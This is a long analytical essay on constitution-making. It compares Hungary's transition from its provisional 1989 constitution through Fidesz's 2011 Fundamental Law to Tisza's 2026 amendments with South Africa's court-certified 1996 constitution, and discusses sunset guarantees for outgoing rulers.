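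Hungary's last communist-era parliament passed the constitutional changes, which took effect on 23 October 1989, the anniversary of the 1956 uprising. The changes formally amended the 1949 constitution but in substance created a new one, with a multi-party system, a list of rights and a powerful Constitutional Court. According to the preamble, the text was provisional, meant to ease a peaceful transition to a constitutional state until the country adopted a new constitution.

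Like the West German drafters forty years earlier, the Hungarians said that a final constitution would come but not how. The provisional text worked well, so the parties had less and less need of a second stage. In April 1990 the largest party, the Hungarian Democratic Forum, and its main rival, the Free Democrats, made a pact that reduced the number of laws needing a two-thirds majority and made it harder to bring down a government. Anyone could challenge a law before the Constitutional Court, which abolished the death penalty in October 1990.

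### The attempt of 1995–97

Hungary's only serious attempt to agree on a final text came after the Socialists, successors to the former ruling party, won the 1994 election. With their coalition partners, the Free Democrats, they held 278 of 386 seats, or 72 percent, and could have passed a constitution alone, but they decided not to. In 1995 parliament added a clause to the existing constitution requiring four-fifths of its members to approve the rules for preparing a new one, so the coalition needed opposition votes. Under the rules parliament then adopted, a proposal in the drafting committee needed the support of at least five of the six parliamentary parties.

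The coalition's restraint gave many people the power to stop the process. In June 1996 the committee's outline failed in parliament because a group of Socialists, some of them ministers, wanted stronger social rights and withheld their votes. Parliament passed a revised outline later that year, but no text followed, and by 1997 the parties were thinking about the next election. The high threshold was probably not the main cause, since members of the largest party caused the first failure. The provisional constitution was causing little hardship, and no deadline forced a choice.

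### One party's Fundamental Law

In 2010 Fidesz, by then a conservative party under Viktor Orbán, won 53 percent of the vote with its small Christian Democratic ally. Under the election law, this gave them 263 of the 386 seats, or 68 percent. The four-fifths rule was an obstacle to a new constitution, although some lawyers thought it had lapsed with the parliament that made it. Fidesz settled the question in July by repealing the rule, which it could do with only a two-thirds vote.

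Over the following months the Socialists and the green party LMP left the drafting committee in protest, after the government had stripped the Constitutional Court of most of its power to review tax and budget laws. A few Fidesz and Christian Democratic politicians then wrote the text. One of them, József Szájer, told reporters that he had worked on it on his tablet. Parliament received the bill in mid-March 2011 and passed it on 18 April by 262 votes to 44, with the Socialists and LMP boycotting the vote. The government sent voters a questionnaire but held no referendum.

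The provisional constitution was the legal basis for Hungary's new Fundamental Law. Parliament's constitutional committee noted in its *Kiegészítő ajánlás* ("Supplementary recommendation", 2011) that the bill needed the votes of two-thirds of all members under Article 24(3) of the old text. The Fundamental Law cites that article as its authority, while its preamble declares the constitution of 1949 invalid. The provisional label also helped the new law's supporters, who could say they were finishing what the negotiators of 1989 had put off. In a working paper on the new constitution, Patyi, Szalay and Varga (2011) call the old text the "provisional constitution". They proposed to found the new one on the Hungarian nation, including Hungarians abroad, instead of the people.

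The Fundamental Law also extended the use of "cardinal laws", which need a two-thirds majority to pass or change. According to Gizińska's *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power* (2026), these laws came to cover about 35 areas, from family policy to taxation, and Fidesz gave the heads of courts and oversight bodies long terms of office. A later government with an ordinary majority could not have changed these laws or replaced these officials.

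### The Hungarian paradox

Andrew Arato, who advised the Hungarian parliament on constitutional questions in 1996 and 1997, sees a paradox in this. In 1989 Hungary followed his model of staged founding more closely than almost any other country, and this is partly why the settlement could end as it did. The negotiators insisted on legal continuity, so they kept the existing requirement that two-thirds of a single chamber approve constitutional changes. This requirement had been no obstacle under one-party rule, but it looked demanding in a divided parliament. The negotiators also wrote an interim text so complete that replacing it was not urgent. They set no separate procedure for the final constitution, so it could be adopted under the ordinary amendment rule.

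Hungary's election law gave large parties extra seats in order to produce stable governments. In 1990 the Democratic Forum got 42 percent of the seats with 25 percent of the vote, and in 1994 the Socialists got 54 percent of the seats with 33 percent. A party that won half the vote was likely to hold two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to replace the constitution lawfully without the support of other parties.

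A protected second stage might not have stopped Fidesz. The four-fifths rule was such a protection, and it failed because two-thirds of parliament could repeal it. A rule like this has to cover its own repeal, and somebody outside the majority has to enforce it, as the Constitutional Court did in South Africa. Even with such a rule, an unscrupulous party with 68 percent of the seats would have found other methods, but it would have had to break the law openly, which Fidesz never needed to do.

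Poland's constitution, like Hungary's, can be amended with a two-thirds parliamentary majority, which in Poland means two-thirds of the Sejm together with a majority in the Senate. The nationalist Law and Justice party governed Poland from 2015 to 2023 with aims much like Orbán's. It packed the Constitutional Tribunal, reorganised the courts by ordinary statute and did a great deal of damage. But it never had the votes to amend the constitution, mostly because the 1997 constitution requires proportional elections to the Sejm. In 2019, the party won 51 percent of the seats with 44 percent of the vote.

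### Tisza's majority and the amendments of 2026

On 12 April 2026 Tisza, a new party led by Péter Magyar, ended sixteen years of Fidesz government. In *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (2026), Sadurski, a Polish constitutional scholar, notes that Tisza won 70 percent of the seats with 54 percent of the vote, almost exactly Fidesz's result in 2022. Turnout was higher this time, at 79 percent, and no party had ever won so many votes. But Fidesz still won 38 percent of the vote, which gave it 26 percent of the seats.

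In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office and counted past service, which bars Orbán, who had served twenty. András László, a member of the European Parliament, complained in the Washington Examiner's *Hungary changes constitution to ban Viktor Orban reelection* that the rule applied to only one man.

The government published a much larger package, the 17th amendment, on 22 June and gave the public five days to comment. Parliament passed it on 13 July by 139 votes to six, with Fidesz boycotting the session, as bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (2026) records. Its provisions pull in different directions:

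- It ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024. His successor serves until a new constitution takes effect, and for five years at most.
- It restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four of the fifteen, including the court's president.
- It returned to the Constitutional Court its full power to review tax and budget laws and its right to choose its own president, and gave judges more say over who leads the ordinary courts.
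- It shortened the list of cardinal laws and took away the Budget Council's veto over the state budget.
- It barred anybody with twelve years in parliament from standing again, counting past service. Gizińska calculates that 22 of Fidesz's 52 members will have to leave.

Sulyok had tried to prevent his removal before the draft was public. He asked the Constitutional Court whether an amendment could end an official's term, and he put a similar question to the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. Seven constitutional judges withdrew because of a conflict of interest, and the court took the case off its agenda. The Venice Commission did not plan to discuss the matter until October. Racz (2026) reports in *The constitutional amendment went through without legal problems* that Sulyok, in the end, unexpectedly signed the amendment that dismissed him.

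### Whether two-thirds should undo what two-thirds made

The government's main argument is that winning the election had not given it control of the state. Gizińska describes how a handful of officials chosen by the losing side could have forced a new election. The Budget Council, staffed with Fidesz appointees, could have vetoed the budget, and a president may dissolve parliament if there is no budget by the end of March. Impeaching the president was not realistic, because it requires proof of a deliberate breach of the law and the Constitutional Court, whose judges Fidesz had elected, makes the decision.

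In *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the Hungarian constitutional lawyer Nóra Chronowski defends the removal of President Sulyok. She notes that the clause has a declared purpose and a limited duration, and that parliament could have elected him again. He had signed without comment the 15th amendment of 2025, which allowed the government to suspend the citizenship of dual nationals. She thinks he began defending the constitution only when his own job was in danger. She also recalls that Fidesz had ended officials' terms in the same way in its 2011 constitution, which dismissed the president of the Supreme Court and the data protection commissioner.

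That precedent can also be used against her. The European courts condemned both dismissals, and the European Court of Human Rights held that Hungary had removed the Supreme Court president, András Baka, because he had criticised the government. Chronowski answers that Fidesz was dismantling the rule of law and Tisza is restoring it, but the next majority could make a similar claim. Human Rights Watch, in *Hungary* (2026), compared the plan with the methods of the Fidesz years, and other critics warned that any future two-thirds majority could now cut short the term of anyone it disliked.

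The most useful criticism comes from three lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, who wanted Sulyok gone. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) accept that officials who check the government in a healthy democracy may prop up the old regime in a country like Hungary. They object that the government took five days over the removal, covered it in one sentence of the amendment and gave almost no reasons for it. They also think the government was too timid with the Constitutional Court. A retirement age removes judges according to when they were born. Parliament could instead have ended the terms of every judge chosen by one party alone, then given the opposition a real part in choosing their successors. Tisza has kept the old method of choosing judges. Amnesty International criticised it in July for filling a seat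 on the court with its own two-thirds majority, according to Népszava's *Maga választhatná meg elnökét az Alkotmánybíróság, nem pedig az Országgyűlés* (2026).

The amendment seems well justified where it removed an obstacle that could have kept the government from governing, and where it returned power to courts that may rule against Tisza. The case for the twelve-year limit on members of parliament is weak. Nothing urgent required it, and it mostly affects the opposition, since most of Tisza's members are new. The speed is also hard to defend. In *Draft 17th Amendment to the Fundamental Law* (2026), the Helsinki Committee had asked for a longer consultation, partly so that the officials concerned could not hide behind procedural complaints.

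### The bill of December 2026

Magyar argued for a new constitution by telling parliament on 22 June that neither the transition's provisional constitution nor the Fundamental Law of 2011 had become the constitution of the whole nation (Ancsy, 2026, *új alkotmánynak széles társadalmi részvételre, nyilvános vitákra, politikai konszenzusra kell épülnie*). This criticism is fair to the 2011 text but less fair to the 1989 one, which every large party helped to write or later governed under, although few Hungarians felt much attachment to it.

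On 4 December the government published a bill on how to prepare the new constitution (Molnár 2026, *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*). The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and Magyar expects the whole process to take about a year. A 40-member Constitution-Making Body would assist the government. The governing party would nominate ten members, the opposition parties in parliament six, and parties outside parliament four. Civil organisations concerned with the rule of law would nominate seven, law faculties and research institutions ten, and the bar association, the National Judicial Council and the prosecutor general one each.

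The governing party would therefore be a minority in the body, but the body would make no decisions. Gábor (2026) reports in *Így készül az új alkotmány* that the political scientist Gábor Török sees real self-restraint in the proposal but also points out that the government will write the final text. Tisza can then pass it with its own votes. The 1995 coalition let its opponents block a new constitution, and none was adopted. Fidesz gave its opponents no say, and its constitution lasted as long as its majority. An association of lawyers quoted by Illik (2026) in *Nem szexi téma az alkotmányozás, de azzá lehet tenni* wants a text that the losers of the next election will also regard as theirs. Tisza is offering its opponents a hearing, which may not be enough to achieve that.

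The remaining check is the referendum Magyar has promised. According to Bódog (2026), he told an interviewer that there would be a new constitution by 2030 but that he could not guarantee it would take effect, because the voters would decide. *Az ellenzék tehet keresztbe Magyar Péter alkotmányozási terveinek* (2026), an article in Magyar Nemzet, a newspaper close to Fidesz, argues that the vote could easily be invalid under the present rules. Under the Fundamental Law, a referendum is valid only if more than half of all eligible voters cast valid ballots. In the April election, turnout was 79 percent and Fidesz took 38 percent of the vote. If Fidesz's voters stayed at home and everyone else voted again, turnout would be about 49 percent. Poland's 1997 constitutional referendum would not have met this threshold either.

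Tisza could use its two-thirds majority to lower the threshold, but it would then be changing the rules of a vote it wants to win. It could also offer Fidesz enough to make a boycott unattractive. Its best offer may be a change to the election law, which Magyar says must happen before the next election anyway. A more proportional system would give Fidesz more seats for the same votes and make it unlikely that any party, including Tisza, could again rewrite the constitution alone. If the referendum fails, the Fundamental Law stays in force with Tisza's amendments. That outcome would suit a government that can amend the law at will, which gives the opposition a reason to bargain before the vote.

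## South Africa: agreed principles and a court that checked the final text

South Africa's negotiators, unlike Hungary's, agreed on rules for making the final constitution. Their interim constitution of 1993 set out how an elected assembly would write the final text, listed 34 principles the text had to follow, and gave a new Constitutional Court the power to reject it. The court rejected the assembly's text in September 1996 and approved an amended version in December, the first time any court had certified a constitution.

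### The deadlock over who should write it

Under apartheid, South Africa's system of racial rule, the white minority governed and the black majority had no vote in national elections. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk's government legalised the African National Congress (ANC), the largest liberation movement, and offered to negotiate. Formal talks opened in December 1991 at the Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA).

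All the main parties wanted a new constitution, but they disagreed about who had the right to write it. The ANC held that only representatives elected by all South Africans could do so, which ruled out its own unelected negotiators too. De Klerk's National Party was prepared to give up power but expected to lose any free election heavily. If the winners then wrote the constitution, National Party supporters would have no assurance about their property, schools or language, so the party wanted to settle the terms before the election.

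CODESA broke down in May 1992, when the parties could not agree on the majority an elected assembly would need to adopt the constitution. The ANC offered 70 percent for most of the text, but the National Party insisted on 75, which would have made it easier for minorities to block the text. The ANC called strikes and marches, and in September soldiers shot dead 28 marchers at Bisho in the eastern Cape. Later that month the two sides agreed that an elected assembly would write the final constitution, bound only by principles settled beforehand. The ANC also came to accept a "sunset clause", under which the old rulers would keep a share of government for some years.

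Talks resumed in 1993, with committees of legal experts preparing drafts for the politicians, starting with the principles. *South Africa Introductory Notes*, by the legal scholar Venter, explains that many parties took part, but agreement between the government and the ANC counted as "sufficient consensus", whatever the others thought. The outcome let the ANC tell its voters that their representatives would write the constitution, while the governing National Party could promise its supporters that those representatives would have to keep to the agreed terms and that judges would check that they did.

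### The interim constitution and its deadlock steps

According to Peace Accords Matrix's *Constitutional Reform*, 21 parties approved the interim constitution on 17 November 1993. The old parliament, in which black Africans had no seats, passed it on 22 December by 247 votes to 45, so the change was legal under the regime it ended. It took full effect on 27 April 1994, the day of the first election open to everyone. It was South Africa's first supreme law; until then Parliament had been sovereign, and courts could not strike down its statutes for violating rights. The interim constitution added a bill of rights, nine provinces with their own legislatures, and the Constitutional Court.

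The new National Assembly had 400 members, and the Senate had 90, ten for each province. Sitting together, they formed the Constitutional Assembly, so the country's ordinary parliament also wrote the final constitution.

Some of the 34 principles stated broad commitments, such as a separation of powers "with appropriate checks and balances" or "all universally accepted fundamental rights". Others were narrower, requiring special procedures and special majorities for constitutional amendments, an independent Auditor-General to check the public accounts, and a fair pension for members of the public service. The interim constitution prohibited any amendment to the principles or the certification requirement. Hungary's four-fifths rule had no such protection, which later allowed Fidesz to remove it.

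The negotiators also wrote down what would happen if the assembly could not agree:

1. The assembly had two years from the National Assembly's first sitting to adopt a text by two-thirds of all its members. Clauses on the provinces also needed two-thirds of the Senate.
2. If a text won only a simple majority, a panel of independent constitutional experts had 30 days to propose changes that might win over two-thirds.
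3. If that failed, a simple majority could send a text, once the court had certified it, to a referendum, where it needed 60 percent of the votes.
4. If the voters rejected it, or the two years ran out, the president had to dissolve Parliament. A newly elected assembly would then have one year and would need only 60 percent of its members.

The ANC had 312 of the 490 seats, 15 short of two-thirds, and had won about 63 percent of the national vote. The thresholds therefore fell towards the ANC's level of support. If negotiations broke down and it kept that support, it could win the referendum or write the constitution alone in the next assembly. The other parties were protected by the harm a breakdown would do to everyone, and by the principles, which would still apply at every step.

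The panel's 30 days had to fit inside the two years, so in March 1996 the parties had to either pass a text by simple majority by 8 April or amend the interim constitution. They amended it so that the panel could start work after the final vote on 8 May. The amending act kept the 60 percent threshold and the duty to dissolve Parliament.

### Two million submissions and a few closed rooms

The assembly tried to involve the whole country in its work, as its executive director, Hassen Ebrahim, describes in South African History Online's *The public participation process*. Between February and August 1995, more than 200 members held 26 public meetings, mostly in rural and poor areas, and about 20,500 people attended workshops. A weekly radio programme in eight languages reached ten million listeners. The assembly received nearly 1.7 million submissions in the first round. It then distributed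 about five million copies of a working draft and invited comments, which brought in another 250,000.

Almost all the submissions were signatures on petitions about a few subjects, including the death penalty, abortion, pornography and animal rights. In the first round, just over 11,000 submissions, fewer than one in a hundred, had much substance. In the second round, South African History Online's *Negotiating the final constitution*, also by Ebrahim, counts 1,438 submissions apart from petitions. A survey commissioned by the assembly found that its campaign had reached 65 percent of adults in three months, but that people doubted anyone would take their views seriously.

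They had some reason to doubt it. The Constitutional Court had abolished the death penalty in June 1995, although it assumed that most South Africans favoured it for the worst murders, and the final text did not bring it back. The parties discussed the hardest questions in private meetings. In mid-February 1996 the assembly's managers counted 68 unresolved issues. The parties settled most of them at the beginning of April, in three days of talks at Arniston, a remote village on the south coast. Ebrahim defends the secrecy because it let negotiators concede points without appearing in the press to betray their followers. Civic organisations complained that they could not comment on the resulting agreements. The smaller parties had a similar complaint because they often had to wait to hear what the ANC and the National Party had settled.

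Organised groups that could withhold their cooperation had far more influence than the petitioners. The trade union federation COSATU called a national strike for 30 April to stop the bill of rights from giving employers a right to lock out workers. On the night of 7 May, hours before the deadline, the ANC dropped the lockout clause and added a section protecting the Labour Relations Act from constitutional challenge. That night the parties also settled a dispute over Afrikaans-language schools. The National Party wanted a right to schools that taught in only one language, but it accepted a duty on the state to consider such schools as one option, taking into account fairness and the need to redress past discrimination.

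The public programme did more to publicise the constitution than to shape its content. Ebrahim calls it an overwhelming success, but he ran it, and his best evidence is the number of people it reached. Its reach still mattered, because most adults had voted for the first time a year or two earlier. In March 1997 post offices, schools and barracks handed out most of the seven million free copies of the final text, in eleven languages.

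### The court's refusal

On 8 May 1996 the assembly adopted the text with the votes of 86 percent of its members. Inkatha, the Zulu nationalist party led by Mangosuthu Buthelezi, had boycotted the proceedings since 1995 over provincial powers and was absent from the vote. The text could not take effect until the Constitutional Court certified that every provision complied with the principles.

The judges heard argument for nine days in July. Five parties objected, including the National Party, which had just voted for the text, along with 84 private groups and individuals. According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa, at least 47 advocates appeared at the hearing. The judges checked every provision, including those nobody had challenged, because certification would be final and no court, including their own, could later correct a mistake.

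The judges also limited their own review. They read the principles together and according to their purpose, without "technical rigidity". If a clause could be read in two ways, they chose the reading that complied with the principles and told future courts to keep to it except in the most compelling circumstances. Where the principles allowed several models, the assembly was free to choose among them, even if the judges thought its choice unwise.

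On 6 September they refused to certify the text. They called it a monumental achievement that met the overwhelming majority of the requirements, but found failures, which South African History Online's *Certification of the Constitution of the Republic of South Africa 1996* lists. They come down to seven subjects:

| Problem in the May text | Principles breached | Change in the October text |
|---|---|---|
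| Individual employers had no right to bargain collectively | XXVIII | Every employer has that right |
| Sections shielded the Labour Relations Act and the truth commission's law from constitutional review | IV, VII | Both shields removed |
| No special procedure for amendments, and a bill of rights too easy to change | II, XV | Changes to the bill of rights need two-thirds of the National Assembly and six of nine provinces |
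| Weak protection for the Public Protector (an ombudsman) and the Auditor-General | XXIX | 60 percent of the National Assembly to appoint, two-thirds to remove |
| A Public Service Commission with undefined powers | XX, XXIX | Defined powers, and 14 members chosen by ten legislatures |
| No framework for local government or its taxes | X, XXIV, XXV | Categories of municipality, procedures and taxing powers set out |
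| Provincial powers substantially reduced | XVIII.2 | Narrower grounds for national laws to override provincial ones |

The labour clauses show how the judges handled a political bargain. They rejected business groups' argument that collective bargaining had to include a right to lock workers out, which preserved COSATU's main victory. But they struck out the protection the ANC had devised for the Labour Relations Act on the last night, because an ordinary statute cannot be placed above a supreme constitution. The final text contains no right to a lockout, and anyone can challenge the act in court.

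### How the judges compared provincial powers

Principle XVIII.2 forbade the final text to give the provinces powers "substantially less than or substantially inferior to" those they held under the interim constitution. The judges therefore had to compare the two constitutions. They measured most other clauses against the principles alone, and the assembly could depart from the rest of the interim constitution. The negotiators had added Principle XVIII.2 in March 1994, weeks before the election, to win over parties that were refusing to take part. The most important of these was Inkatha, whose base was the province of KwaZulu-Natal.

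The judges went through the powers one subject at a time, asked whether the provinces had gained or lost, and gave each change a weight according to its importance. They called this weighing the baskets. In most subjects the change was small or absent:

- The assembly's lawyers argued that the provinces had gained a stronger voice in Parliament, because a National Council of Provinces would replace the Senate. The judges found no measurable difference.
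- The provinces' taxing and spending powers were much the same. They lost their exclusive right to tax gambling, but gained more secure taxing powers in general.
- They lost operational control over the police, which was the most serious cut.
- They lost some authority over higher education, local government and the pay of traditional leaders.
- The judges could not weigh the new Public Service Commission at all, because the text did not say what it would do.

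Overall, the provinces had plainly lost power. The judges said the most difficult question in the case was whether the loss was substantial. They admitted that the answer was partly subjective and that the assembly might be better placed to give it. The cuts to provincial powers over policing, education, local government and traditional leadership were not enough on their own. The loss became substantial when the judges also counted the rules for settling conflicts between national and provincial laws, because these affected every field in which both could legislate.

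Suppose Parliament and a province had passed conflicting laws on pollution. Under the interim constitution, the provincial law would have prevailed unless the national law met a condition such as being necessary to protect the environment. The May text kept that condition but required courts to presume that a national law met it if the National Council of Provinces had approved the law, so the province would have had to prove that the law was unnecessary. The May text also loosened another condition. The interim constitution had allowed national law to prevail where a matter needed uniform rules to be performed effectively, but the May text allowed Parliament to impose uniform rules when "the interests of the country as a whole" required them.

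The assembly fixed both points. The October text removed the presumption and told courts only to give "due regard" to the council's vote, whether it had approved the law or rejected it. It also restored the test of whether a matter "requires uniformity across the nation" to be dealt with effectively. In *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996), the Constitutional Court of South Africa compared all three versions clause by clause. KwaZulu-Natal's lawyers objected that Parliament could still override provincial laws through "frameworks" and "national policies", which the interim constitution had not mentioned. The judges answered that the need for uniformity limited these too, so any increase in national power was slight. They also found that the provinces had regained a little authority over the police. According to South African History Online's *Certification of the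 Amended Text of the Constitution*, they concluded that the provinces still had less power than under the interim constitution, but not substantially less.

The result depended on fine points of drafting. Reasonable judges could have certified the May text or refused the October one, because the principle sets no threshold for "substantially". The judges still had discretion, but their method limited the argument to identified clauses and showed the assembly which ones to change.

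### From refusal to certification

The refusal caused no crisis. The Los Angeles Times' *High Court Delays S. African Constitution* reported that leaders across the political spectrum welcomed it, and that President Nelson Mandela was confident the assembly could make the changes. On the same day the court also rejected a constitution that KwaZulu-Natal had written for itself, because it claimed too much of the national government's power. The two rulings made it hard for either side to accuse the judges of partisanship, although Mandela had appointed them and several had been close to the ANC. The court's president, Arthur Chaskalson, had been one of Mandela's defence lawyers in the 1960s.

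The procedure helped as well. The judges could not rewrite the text but had to return it with reasons. The assembly then had three months to pass an amended version by two-thirds, taking the reasons into account. In the Constitutional Assembly's *Certification Judgement Opinion* (1996), lawyers advising the assembly suggested a fix for each defect three days after the judgment. According to South African History Online's *Certification of the final constitution*, the parties agreed to renegotiate only what certification required. Otherwise any party unhappy with the bargains made in May could have reopened them.

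The assembly adopted the amended text on 11 October. The liberal Democratic Party, Inkatha, KwaZulu-Natal and eighteen individuals and groups objected, but this time the National Party did not. The court dismissed the objections and certified the text unanimously on 4 December. *The Constitutional Court's second ruling* records the judges' view that the assembly had remedied the defects "conscientiously". The constitution came into force on 4 February 1997.

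### What bound the assembly

The usual account is that the principles bound the assembly because a court would check the text against them. The ANC's conduct at the end of April 1996 is good evidence for this. By then, Ebrahim writes, the National Party had accepted a package of fairly weak provincial powers, and the ANC was under no particular pressure to offer more. It did so anyway, partly because it suspected that the court would not certify the weaker package. The ANC also hoped that the offer would bring Inkatha back, and had been debating wider powers internally for months. In September the judges found even the wider package insufficient. Nobody in the assembly with the votes to block the text had insisted on stronger provinces, and the principle and the court protected Inkatha, which was absent.

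The ANC needed 15 votes from other parties to reach two-thirds. Inkatha was absent, and the National Party had 99 votes. The Democratic Party and the small Pan Africanist Congress together had exactly 15, and the Freedom Front, which represented Afrikaner nationalists, had 14. The ANC preferred the National Party's consent because a constitution that most white voters rejected would have been a poor foundation, and because it dreaded a referendum, even one it could expect to win. The currency had fallen to a record low. On 2 May Cyril Ramaphosa, the ANC politician who chaired the assembly, warned that a referendum could damage the economy and race relations, and that "the centre may not hold".

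Both sides feared a breakdown in the talks, and that fear did not always favour the minority. In the last week, the ANC told the other parties that it would risk a deadlock over schools and property. It got its way on the appointment of judges and the wording of cultural rights. The National Party voted for the text but recorded its protest over the labour clauses, then took its complaints to court.

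The third explanation is that the principles were loose enough for almost any democratic constitution to satisfy them, and many of them were. One required the final text to recognise "legitimate provincial autonomy". The judges said this phrase lacked precision and rejected nearly every objection based on it. They also read "universally accepted" rights as a narrow group, so the assembly could drop rights that the interim constitution had protected. Objections from opponents of abortion, affirmative action and gun control all failed. Most of the successful objections relied on principles that required specific provisions whose absence a judge could identify, such as special majorities for amendments, safeguards for named officials or a framework for local government.

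So the court mattered most where a principle was specific and no strong party in the assembly was defending it. It had little to enforce on the larger design, because the ANC had itself proposed agreed principles in its Harare Declaration of 1989 and shared the aim of a democratic state with a bill of rights. In West Germany, too, the Allies' main demands held because most of the drafters shared them. South Africa's final text kept most of the institutions of 1994, and Venter describes it as firmly built on the interim constitution. This was partly because of the principles and partly because the assembly's members had worked in those institutions for two years and had little reason to start again.

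### Could unelected negotiators bind an elected assembly?

The ANC's original argument conflicted with the compromise it had signed. If only elected representatives could legitimately write the constitution, it is hard to see why negotiators without a mandate should limit what those representatives wrote, or why ten judges should be able to reject a text that 86 percent of the assembly had supported. The Pan Africanist Congress took this view of the timetable, at least. In its first submission to the assembly, the PAC (1994) accepted the two-year limit as a target but said it was not "cast in stone" and that the assembly could extend it if necessary.

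The judges accepted that the negotiators had no mandate and that the interim constitution had no claim to lasting legitimacy. For that reason, they held the assembly to the agreed principles but let it discard the rest of the interim constitution. Voters had also elected the assembly under rules that included the principles, although they could not reject the principles and still elect an assembly.

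The principles that the negotiators agreed in 1993 bound the founding assembly for less than three years. Once the court had certified the final text, nobody could ask a court to check it against the principles again. Parliament, which the principles did not bind, could then amend the text under the constitution's own rules. It can reduce the provinces' powers today if it has the required majorities and the provinces' consent.

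The strongest defence of limiting the elected assembly is practical. In 1993 the National Party still controlled the army and the police, and it would not have agreed to an election whose winners could write the constitution without limits. The realistic alternative to a limited assembly was more years of violence. This argument justifies only the limits that some party would have left the negotiations over. It fits the rule on provincial powers well, since the negotiators added it to bring in parties that were refusing to take part. It also fits the guarantee of fair pensions for public servants, because the old government's officials were still running the state and the ANC needed them to stay in their jobs.

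## Temporary guarantees to outgoing rulers: South Africa, Zimbabwe, Chile and Sudan

South Africa's agreed principles limited what the new constitution could contain. The National Party also wanted a share in governing, and the interim constitution gave it seats in the cabinet for five years. Negotiators often make such offers to rulers who are still strong enough to refuse to leave. The offers usually have an end date, because successors will not agree to permanent ones. A ruler considering one has to judge whether his successors will keep the promise while it lasts, and how he will fare afterwards.

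### The commitment problem

Once a ruler has handed over the army, the treasury and the courts, his successors decide whether to honour the guarantees they gave him. They have less reason to do so each year, as he grows weaker. Even if they were sincere, they cannot bind themselves, let alone whoever wins the next election. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo 2014) summarises James Fearon's 1998 version, in which a minority that expects to become weaker may do better to fight at once than to accept a constitution whose guarantees nobody can enforce later.

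Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, found the same difficulty at the end of civil wars. Two countries that make peace keep their armies, but the two sides in a civil war have to merge or disband theirs, so each is defenceless just when the other has most to gain by cheating. She examined 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. The two sides negotiated seriously in 17 of them. An outside power guaranteed the settlement in six of those, and she counts all six as successes, meaning that the war ended for at least five years. Only two of the other eleven succeeded, in Colombia and Yemen, where neither side had a large army to disband. But six cases are few, and one is Lebanon in 1976, although most historians date the end of that war to 1990. Outside powers may also prefer to guarantee settlements that already look likely to hold.

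*A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar* (Fearon and Francois, 2026) argues that a constitutional veto is not enough to protect outgoing rulers. Myanmar's generals wrote a constitution in 2008 that gave the army a quarter of the seats in parliament, enough to block any amendment, and barred the opposition leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, from the presidency. When her party won the 2015 election, it created a new post for her above the president. The generals could either accept this or stage a coup, and they accepted. Their real protection was their control of things that parliament could not take away by legislation, including local administration, the jade trade and the largest business groups. The new government would have had to risk a violent fight to seize them.

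### A worked example

Suppose staying in power is worth 10 a year to a ruler, but each year there is a 25 percent chance of a revolt that leaves him with nothing. He gets 10 this year, 7.5 on average next year, 5.6 the year after, and so on, for a total of 10 ÷ 0.25 = 40.

His opponents offer him a guarantee worth 8 a year for *N* years, perhaps cabinet seats and immunity from prosecution. Each year there is a chance *c* that they cancel it, after which he gets nothing. The offer is worth

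8 × (1 − (1 − *c*)^*N*) ÷ *c*

and he should accept if this comes to more than 40.

| Yearly chance of cancellation | 5 years | 7 years | 10 years | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 32.8 | 41.7 | 52.1 | 80.0 |
| 25 percent | 24.4 | 27.7 | 30.2 | 32.0 |
| 10 percent for three years, then 50 percent | 30.4 | 32.6 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

At a 10 percent risk of cancellation, he refuses a five-year guarantee but accepts a seven-year one. At 25 percent he refuses a guarantee of any length, because even one with no end date is worth only 32. The dividing line is 20 percent, where a guarantee with no end date is worth exactly 40. Above that, the negotiators gain nothing by arguing over the number of years and need to make the guarantee harder to cancel.

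The bottom row is probably the most realistic. Officers whom the old ruler promoted still command the army for the first three years, so cancelling the guarantee is dangerous. After that, they retire. Doubling the term from five years to ten adds less than 3, because the old ruler can no longer defend the guarantee in the extra years.

The ruler also cares about what happens after the guarantee ends. Suppose he expects a safe retirement worth 15 if the guarantee runs its full term. With a 10 percent risk of cancellation each year, a five-year guarantee has a 59 percent chance of lasting that long, so the prospect of retirement adds 8.9. This raises his total to 41.6, which is enough for him to accept five years. He can therefore accept fewer years of special treatment if he trusts the courts or his party can win votes.

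The example leaves out the successors, who must also prefer the deal to a fight. Fearon and Francois include this condition in their model, and it limits how generous a guarantee can be. If a guarantee gives the old rulers too much, the new government does better by breaking it.

### South Africa: five years in the cabinet

The idea of a sunset clause came, unexpectedly, from Joe Slovo, chairman of the South African Communist Party and a former chief of staff of the ANC's armed wing. In *Negotiations* (Slovo, 1992), an article in the party's journal, he suggested compulsory power-sharing for a fixed number of years and job security for officials, soldiers and police. In an interview, *ANC radical softens his line* (Carlin, 1992), he spoke of three to five years after the adoption of a new constitution.

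Slovo reasoned that neither side had won the struggle, and that an election would give the ANC office without control of the state, because the same people would still run the ministries, the courts and the army. He thought that most of them cared more about their pensions than about politics, and that if they felt secure, the few who wanted to sabotage the new government would find little support.

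Many in the ANC were furious. Dixon (1992), in *Winning democracy in South Africa*, reports that Pallo Jordan, a member of its National Working Committee, accused the movement of "building its own funeral pyre". He argued that lenient treatment encouraged repressive forces. Slovo replied that nobody could promise a better balance of forces in two years, and that meanwhile the economy was getting worse for ANC supporters. He ruled out permanent power-sharing and any arrangement that let a minority paralyse the cabinet. In November 1992 the committee adopted a strategy based largely on Slovo's paper.

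The interim constitution of 1993 followed the outline. A party with at least 80 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could name a deputy president, and one with at least 20 was entitled to a proportional share of cabinet posts. If fewer than two parties reached 80 seats, the two largest each named a deputy. The cabinet was to seek consensus, but the minority had no veto. Officials kept their jobs on existing terms. In the 1994 election the National Party won 82 seats, so de Klerk became a deputy president. Peace Accords Matrix counts six ministers from his party, including de Klerk. Inkatha also joined the cabinet.

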